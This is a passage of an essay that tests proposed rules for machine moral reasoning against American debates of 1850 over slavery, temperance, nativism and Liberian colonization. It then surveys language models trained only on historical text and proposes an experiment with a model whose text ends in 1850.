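4. Prefer decisions that leave room to undo a mistake, especially for those who would suffer from it.
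5. Let outside evidence reopen a verdict, including one that seems settled.

Questioning the people burdened by a practice fills the worst gap in the record, which had millions of words from slaveholders and very few from slaves. It also limits the designer's freedom, under idealized reflection, to decide what the enslaved really wanted. Someone in 1850 could have justified it by comparison with the courts, where judges were supposed to hear both parties. Thousands of people who had escaped were living in the North and in Canada, so it was also practical. In 1855 the Boston journalist Benjamin Drew interviewed more than a hundred of them in Canada for a book. Planters could have objected that only the discontented escaped. The machine could then have talked privately with people who were still enslaved, which planters had no reason to refuse if they believed their own claims that slaves were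 content.

The rule about silence keeps the machine from counting everyone who did not protest as a supporter. Richards, a legal scholar, argues that the repression of speech deprived the South, and for a long time the nation, of reasonable public discussion of slavery. Suppose the penalties were so harsh that 99 percent of objectors kept quiet, as did everyone who accepted slavery. A person's silence would then raise the odds that they accepted slavery by a factor of only 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The principle was familiar in 1850, when courts refused to rely on confessions that officers had obtained by threats.

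Turning a reason against the people it benefits corrects for self-interest, which can give a profitable belief too much weight when a machine looks for coherence. Benjamin Franklin used this test in 1790, after a Georgia congressman defended slavery in the House. He wrote a satire in which an Algerian official uses the same arguments to defend enslaving Christians. The official argues that nobody else would work the fields and that the captives are better off among true believers. Americans who had been outraged when Algiers enslaved their sailors could not easily accept those arguments. A builder in 1850 had enough reason to adopt the rule in the legal maxim that nobody should be the judge in his own case.

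This rule has a limit, because a planter could reply that race made the cases different. The machine would then have to check his factual claims about race. And if he sincerely said that he too ought to be a slave if he were inferior, the rule would not exclude his reason.

Reversibility protects against the machine's own errors. Americans already valued it, since their Constitution provides for its own amendment. Delaying abolition would have done the enslaved permanent harm, as would keeping options open under idealized reflection, although planters could have called delay the reversible option. Historians estimate that very roughly 3 percent of enslaved people died each year, so about 96,000 people would have died in slavery for every year the country waited.

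Admitting outside evidence corrects for a narrow debate in which southern writers increasingly read one another. The idea of revising a judgment on new evidence was familiar in 1850, since courts granted new trials when important evidence came to light. The rule works only if both sides say beforehand what result would count against them. Otherwise later observers can interpret any result to fit the views they already hold, as Carlyle and Bigelow did with the sugar figures. The rule must also admit evidence against the antislavery side. If a massacre had followed emancipation in Antigua, the machine would have had to take that seriously.

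Applied to slavery, these rules lead to abolition. The testimony of people who had escaped would have established a grave complaint, and the silence of those still on the plantations would have done little to weaken it. The arguments from profit and custom fail when the roles are reversed, and emancipation in the West Indies had undermined the argument that freeing people was dangerous. Since each year of delay did permanent harm, the machine should have favored ending slavery soon, whether or not the owners agreed.

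All of this depends on the moral premise that everyone's objections count, which many white Americans would have denied. A builder could have defended this premise the same way as the general wording of the equality principle, by refusing to assume who counts before the inquiry began.

### Liquor, Catholics and Liberia

The rules should not endorse every cause that had passionate supporters in 1850. Anderson (2014), in *Interview by Simon Cushing*, concedes that social movements are not progressive in themselves, and asks what distinguishes those that lead to moral learning. One possibility she considers is that they speak truth to power. That test is hard to apply because nearly every movement believes it passes, and the five rules give more definite answers.

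The campaign to ban liquor is the hardest case. Drinking burdened drunkards' wives and children, who could not vote. In most states a wife's wages belonged to her husband, and courts generally did not let her testify against him, except about violence toward her. Under the rules, the system would therefore have considered her complaint seriously and given less weight to her earlier silence. Her youngest children could not have answered questions, so somebody would have had to speak for them.

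A ban would also have burdened people, including moderate drinkers and the German immigrants for whom beer was part of ordinary life, so the machine would have had to question them too. Outside evidence was mixed. In 1838 Massachusetts banned sales of less than fifteen gallons of spirits. One seller got around the law by charging customers to see a pig with painted stripes and giving each a free drink, and the state repealed the law in 1840. Meanwhile the Washingtonians, a society founded by drinkers, had persuaded many people to stop drinking without the help of a law.

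The machine would probably have supported giving wives control of their wages and an easier way to leave a violent husband. It might have supported trying a ban on alcohol in one state, where voters could repeal it, but it would not have had grounds for a permanent national ban. This answer is less decisive than the one for slavery because much of the harm that wives complained of could be reduced while other people went on drinking. An enslaved person's complaint about being owned could be met only by ending the ownership.

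Anti-Catholic nativists wanted immigrants to wait twenty-one years for citizenship instead of five, and many wanted to keep Catholics out of public office. In 1844 mobs in Philadelphia burned two Catholic churches. The people the two proposals would have burdened were easy to find, and most of them objected. The nativists' main reason was that Catholics would obey the pope rather than the law. Few Protestants would have agreed to lose their own rights because of a suspicion about their church. In addition, the chief justice of the United States in 1850, Roger Taney, was a Catholic. The machine would have rejected both proposals. It could still have considered native-born workers' separate complaint that immigration lowered their wages, which might have called for a different remedy.

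Nativism also tests the instruction to check testimony. In 1836 Maria Monk published a best-selling account of her supposed life as a nun in Montreal, where she said priests raped the nuns and killed their babies. A machine that believed everyone who claimed to have suffered would have believed her. But William Stone, a Protestant newspaper editor from New York, inspected the convent that year and found that it did not match her description.

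Frederick Douglass's *Narrative* withstood scrutiny much better. In 1845 a white man from Maryland, A. C. C. Thompson, published a letter calling the book false. He denied the cruelty but acknowledged that he had known Douglass as a slave and knew the people Douglass had named, and Douglass thanked him for confirming these facts.

The system could easily have mistaken the American Colonization Society, which promoted sending free Black Americans to Liberia, for moral progress. Its supporters included James Madison and Henry Clay, and many of them disliked slavery. In January 1817, a few weeks after the society was founded, about three thousand Black Philadelphians met at Bethel Church to consider the idea, and none voted for it. A few thousand Black Americans later chose to go, and the rules would have allowed it. But a machine that asked the people concerned would have rejected plans like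 Robert Breckinridge's, which made leaving the country a condition of freedom.

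## Experiments with language models trained only on old text

Researchers can now train a language model only on text from before a chosen date. This is called a vintage language model, a name from AI researcher Owain Evans's talk *Vintage Large Language Models*. A model trained on what Americans had written by 1850 could replace some of the guesswork about what each refinement procedure would have concluded.

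### Why role-play is a poor substitute

Asking a modern chatbot to answer as an American of 1850 would cost much less than training a model only on old text, but if the chatbot called for abolition, nobody could tell whether the arguments of 1850 were the reason. Its training text covers the Civil War and more than a century of writing that condemns slavery, so its answers about 1850 would be based largely on later accounts.

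Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested whether examples of old prose would help a modern model imitate it. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them. A separate program estimated a date for each continuation, and the researchers compared these dates with the program's estimates for genuine passages, using a measure that is zero when the two sets match. GPT-4o scored 0.310 after one example and 0.350 after twenty, so more examples did not help. GPT-1914, a small model the researchers had trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006.

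Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, brought a smaller version of GPT-4o down to 0.002. Expert readers were harder to fool. They saw four answers to a question about something people now understand differently, such as beriberi, a vitamin deficiency that writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. Asked to find the genuine answer, they picked it 56 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30 percent.

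Newer models are much better at period style. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that when they tell GPT-6 to write a passage from 1884, a dating program usually places it within four years of 1884. Later knowledge is harder to remove than modern style. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a modern model on text from 1750 to 1820 and asked it to fill in missing words. For one sentence, its most likely answer was "pound", in a sense related to cars. A small model trained from scratch on the same text ranked that answer as very unlikely.

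### The models that exist

Researchers usually give the size of a language model in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and the size of its training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released Talkie in April 2026, and *Introducing talkie* describes it as the largest model trained only on old text that they knew of. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) describes the Ranke-4B models, which a team of economic historians in Zurich trained. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) presents TimeCapsule, which began as a student's hobby project.

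| Model | Parameters | Training text | Text ends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 16 billion words, mainly British | 1875 |

All four collections run past 1865, when the United States abolished slavery. If a model with a 1913 cutoff condemned slavery, it could be repeating what people wrote in the half century after abolition. TimeCapsule has only ten years of text from after 1865, but most of its sources come from Britain, which had passed a law against slavery in 1833.

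No documented American model has a training cutoff near 1850. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes the documented vintage models as English-language models with cutoffs between 1875 and 1946. A few much smaller models have an 1850 cutoff. Fittschen and colleagues trained one on text from 1820 to 1850, using only 10 million tokens, or roughly a hundred novels' worth. A programming tutorial, *building llm from scratch part1* (2025), uses London texts from 1500 to 1850 and is meant only for teaching.

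Tests of other prejudices suggest how a model of 1850 would behave before any refinement. In TimeCapsule, the word "progress" is close to "dominion", "conquest" and "empire", whereas in a modern model it is close to "improvement" and "invention". *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", a small model produced the stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one wrote in the style of a population study, with invented, contradictory statistics. An American model of 1850 might likewise imitate the false insanity figures from the 1840 census as readily as a sermon.

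A model's training cutoff also doesn't fix the year it answers from. For *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen asked Talkie a hundred times what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. One reply named Buchanan as president and Lincoln as his expected successor. When Breen asked seventy times about its age, job and home, the answers overwhelmingly described a man, surprisingly often a Londoner, with jobs such as physician and journalist. A model with an 1850 cutoff could similarly answer as if it were the 1820s, when many white Southerners still called slavery an evil.

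### Too little text, badly scanned

Evans estimates that a leading model might need 50 trillion words. TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens are about a thousandth of that, and an American collection ending in 1850 would probably be smaller still. To measure how much training on old text limits a model, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on the modern web, with the same design and amount of computation as Talkie. Talkie did worse on standard tests, though removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Results are poorer with less text. Mr. Chatterbox was trained on 28,035 Victorian books with about 2.9 billion tokens, and Willison (2026) calls it "weak" in the post *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*.

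Evans suggests that a small vintage model could paraphrase its own training text to produce more training text for a larger one. The paraphrases would not add anyone else's testimony, so planters' writing would still outweigh writing by people who had escaped from slavery.

Most old text is also digitized by scanning software that makes mistakes. TimeCapsule puts stray asterisks into its prose, probably because its scans were full of them. It also described a computer as an enlarged lung full of pus. Grigorian and Yaghoobian interpret this as a historically plausible inference, from computation to medical statistics to disease. It could just as well be a weak model lapsing into the language of the medical books that make up 7 percent of its sources. If so, the model could not follow an argument about the Constitution.

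Modern AI can also transcribe scans, but Talkie's builders avoided it because it may introduce modern facts into the text. This risk complicates the use of some promising American material. Digital Commonwealth's *Historical Newspapers Dataset Released* announces almost 1.5 million scans of Massachusetts newspapers from 1795 to 1930, with over 16 billion tokens of AI-transcribed text. The dataset also includes the raw scanner output, so a researcher could check the AI transcription against it.

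### Later knowledge that slips in

Leakage is the presence of later information in a model meant to be trained only on older text. Talkie's training text should end in 1930, yet the model correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. Luo and colleagues found leaks in library stamps, catalog entries and editors' credits. Leaks also come from magazines that libraries date by their first issue, since a journal founded in 1845 may have run until 1900.

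Liu's attempt to build a Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff shows how badly books can be misdated. The first version dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. It mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection had little from after 1644 except scattered material, some from as late as the twentieth century. Liu then used a modern language model to reclassify 9,643 books and deleted paragraphs with obvious signs of a later date. A further check still found at least four books that seem to be from after 1840, as well as a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

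Liu also tested how well the repaired model predicted accounts of different years, using histories it had not been trained on. Relative to a modern model, events after 1840 were about 1.38 times as hard for it to predict as events up to 1820. When Liu compared modern models with one another, the ratio was about 1.00. But the difficulty began to rise before 1840, because historians did not compile the court records for 1821 to 1850 until 1856. None of the tests on the model revealed the late material that Liu knew was there.

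Both problems would affect an American model. Much of the later writing about the 1840s, including many memoirs of slavery, appeared after 1850. Modern editions of Frederick Douglass's *Narrative* usually have an introduction, and a scan that included it would give the model a modern scholar's view of slavery along with Douglass's.

### Teaching an old model to answer questions

Developers normally use examples written by living people or modern chatbots to teach a pretrained model to answer questions. Such examples would bring modern opinions into a model trained only on old text. Talkie's builders used old etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides instead, and Breen thinks this is why the model sounds like someone in a late Victorian parlor.

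Luo and colleagues were stricter, building every answer from a passage written before 1913. A program rejected any answer with a word missing from the passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A modern chatbot, Claude Opus, wrote questions to fit a thousand of these answers, and people checked the questions for later knowledge. The researchers then trained their own 1913 model to write questions for many more answers. Another AI filtered the results, leaving 287,860 question-and-answer pairs.

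This keeps out modern vocabulary, but an answer can still change its author's meaning. For example, "slavery is wrong" can be made from the words of "slavery is not wrong". The AI filters could also favor answers that sound sensible today. For a test about slavery, whole replies from real exchanges would be safer, like those Luo and colleagues used for fifteen dialogues from debates in the British Parliament. For 1850, researchers could use the debates in Congress, or the one between Jonathan Blanchard and Nathan Rice in Cincinnati, as long as they included both sides' replies.

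### What researchers have measured so far

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development has used Talkie to study how people today think about the past. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain. Half of them talked with Talkie and half with GPT-5.5, a modern model. Participants also predicted how their model would complete certain sentences. For example, they guessed whether it would say that it is good, bad or neither for a married woman to take a paying job when her husband can support her, and why.

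The experiment concerned the common belief that people used to be more moral. Before and after the session, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people today and people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

| Group | Past rated above present, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Talked with Talkie | 0.80 points | -0.07 points |
| Talked with GPT-5.5 | 0.61 points | 0.54 points |

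On average, the belief disappeared among people who had talked with Talkie. Their ratings of the past fell, while their ratings of the present hardly changed. The difference between the groups' changes was 0.79 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15).

The result is about people in 2026. Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to such a model does not establish what people of its period believed, because the model extends a partial and unevenly preserved written record. They also note that Talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in style and ability as well as in its cutoff, so the cutoff alone may not explain the effect. They sampled many answers from each model, discarded any that were incoherent or hard for a modern reader to understand, and then favored the position the model took most often. A researcher who did this with an 1850 model would get its majority view on slavery and miss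 any abolitionist answers.

*Chronologic* tests whether a model can answer from a particular point of view within a period. The benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, and most of the harder ones specify who is answering. One asks how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as an Indian nationalist historian would have answered in 1922. That historian wrote that Indians had started it themselves. A wrong answer choice comes from an 1882 British government report that credited Macaulay.

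The best model depends on the form of the test. When the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to genuine and false answers, Talkie came first among the models they could test this way. On questions that called for a short passage from a given viewpoint, it gave the genuine answer a higher probability than the false ones 25 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a much larger modern model. When the models wrote their own answers to such questions, GPT-5.6 scored highest, at 71.7, and Talkie scored 32.9. Genuine answers average 90 on this scale. The modern models tended to exaggerate, adding "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have used them and making women too pious.

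The paper adds that published writing over-represents elites, and that a model of people picked at random "from the streets of 1850" would need a different test. This matters for several refinement procedures, such as counting everyone's judgments. That procedure requires a model that can answer as a Charleston planter, an Ohio laborer or a woman enslaved in Mississippi, but women enslaved in Mississippi left almost nothing in print.

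### An experiment for 1850

A direct test would start with American text written by December 31, 1850, including newspapers, sermons, court reports, debates, convention proceedings and the narratives of people who had escaped. Researchers would need to date each item by when its author wrote it and remove later prefaces and notes. They would then train four versions of the model:

1. One uses the whole collection.
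2. One leaves out everything by Black authors.
3. One leaves out the same amount of text chosen at random, to show whether any change in the second version comes merely from having less text.
4. One repeats the Black-authored texts until they make up 15.7 percent of the training, the Black share of the population in 1850.

The second version requires sorting by article, because *The Liberator* and other white-owned papers printed letters and speeches by Black Americans. The fourth requires repeating the work of Black authors during training, and the model might start reproducing it verbatim. If they wrote 40 million tokens in a collection of 3 billion (both figures are guesses), the model would have to train on their work about fourteen times for each pass through the rest.

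Fittschen and colleagues trained each of their models three times from different random starting points. Doing the same here would be wise, and would require twelve training runs. Liu trained models of 294 million parameters, differing only in their text, in about four hours each on a single chip, so a first attempt with twelve runs of that size could take two days. However, models that small may be too weak to follow an argument, and collecting and dating the text would take far longer than the training.

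The researchers would then run all seven families of refinement procedure on every version.

| Procedure | How to run it |
|---|---|
| Preference aggregation | Draw answers in the voices of different Americans, in proportion to the census, and count them |
| Dissenter weighting | Weight the same answers by stake or independence, using weights justified from sources of 1850 |
| Coherence maximization | Have the model label statements from the period so that the labels fit together |
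| Extending stated principles | Supply the generally worded principles and ask which practices break them |
| Idealized reflection | Show the model the evidence available in 1850, in many different orders |
| Trend projection | Train further versions ending in 1830 and 1840, and project the change |
| Revision through contestation | Let testimony and replies change the verdict, under rules fixed beforehand |

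Some of these methods don't require chat training. For example, Internal Coherence Maximization, which Alizadeh and colleagues ran on modern base models, could also run on one trained only on old text. Trend projection would need new models trained from scratch, because the models in *ProgressGym* were built from a modern one.

Each procedure also needs a verdict that no modern reader has to interpret. American debating societies recorded that they had decided a question in the affirmative or the negative, so a researcher could end a prompt just before that word and compare the two probabilities:

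$$s = \frac{P(\text{affirmative})}{P(\text{affirmative}) + P(\text{negative})}$$

The questions would cover restriction, condemnation and abolition separately. Half of them should ask the reverse, such as whether slavery ought to continue, in case the model tends to give one of the two words whatever the question. The score for these reversed questions is $1 - s$. Before training anything, the researchers would publish the wording, the settings of every procedure and the passing score, perhaps an average of at least two thirds in all three runs.

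They would ask in the same way about banning liquor, votes for women, a twenty-one-year wait for citizenship, compulsory removal to Liberia, and the ban on flogging in the navy, which Congress passed in September 1850. If a procedure endorsed all these changes along with abolition, its answers would probably reflect the fact that people who write about reforms tend to favor them.

### How to interpret the results

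The raw model's answers might favor abolition before any procedure is applied. In that case, the verdict would come from the mix of texts, not from the procedures. If the raw model's answers favored slavery and a procedure changed them to favor abolition, without also making them favor every other reform, that would be evidence for the procedure.

Comparing the four versions would help explain such a result. If a procedure reached the conclusion that slavery should be abolished with the whole collection and with random text removed, but not with Black authors removed, their testimony would have been necessary. If it also reached that conclusion without them, white Americans' writing would have been enough. If it did so only when Black-authored texts made up 15.7 percent of the training text, the builder's choice of weights would matter more than the procedure.

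Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might fail simply because it is weak. The researchers could test it on arguments of the same form about subjects that nobody disputed, such as whether a general rule about debts covers a particular debtor. If it could not follow those, its failure on slavery would be little evidence about the procedure. They could also train another version with the modern prefaces left in. If a few hundred pages of later writing reversed the verdict, even a pass by the cleaned version would be doubtful, since Liu's tests missed similar contamination.

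Even if a model trained only on text from before the cutoff concluded that slavery should be abolished, its answer could partly reflect the choices of people who lived after 1850. Evans says that the future affects which old data we have, because "what we store is a function of what we care about". After the Civil War, librarians had new reasons to keep abolitionist writing, and later scholars had reasons to reprint and scan it. If one in ten pages about slavery favored abolition in 1850, and those pages were five times as likely as the others to reach a digital collection, they would make up about 36 percent of the pages about slavery that the model learned from, even though all of them were written before the cutoff.

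The choice of library can have a similar effect. Almost 98 percent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's collections, and an 1850 model built the same way would depend heavily on what a library near Boston had kept. Researchers could partly correct for this by weighting Southern newspapers by circulation, since the 1850 census recorded how many copies newspapers printed in each state. They could not recover lost papers, some of which were abolitionist. In 1872 a fire at Douglass's house in Rochester destroyed his own bound volumes of the newspapers he had edited.
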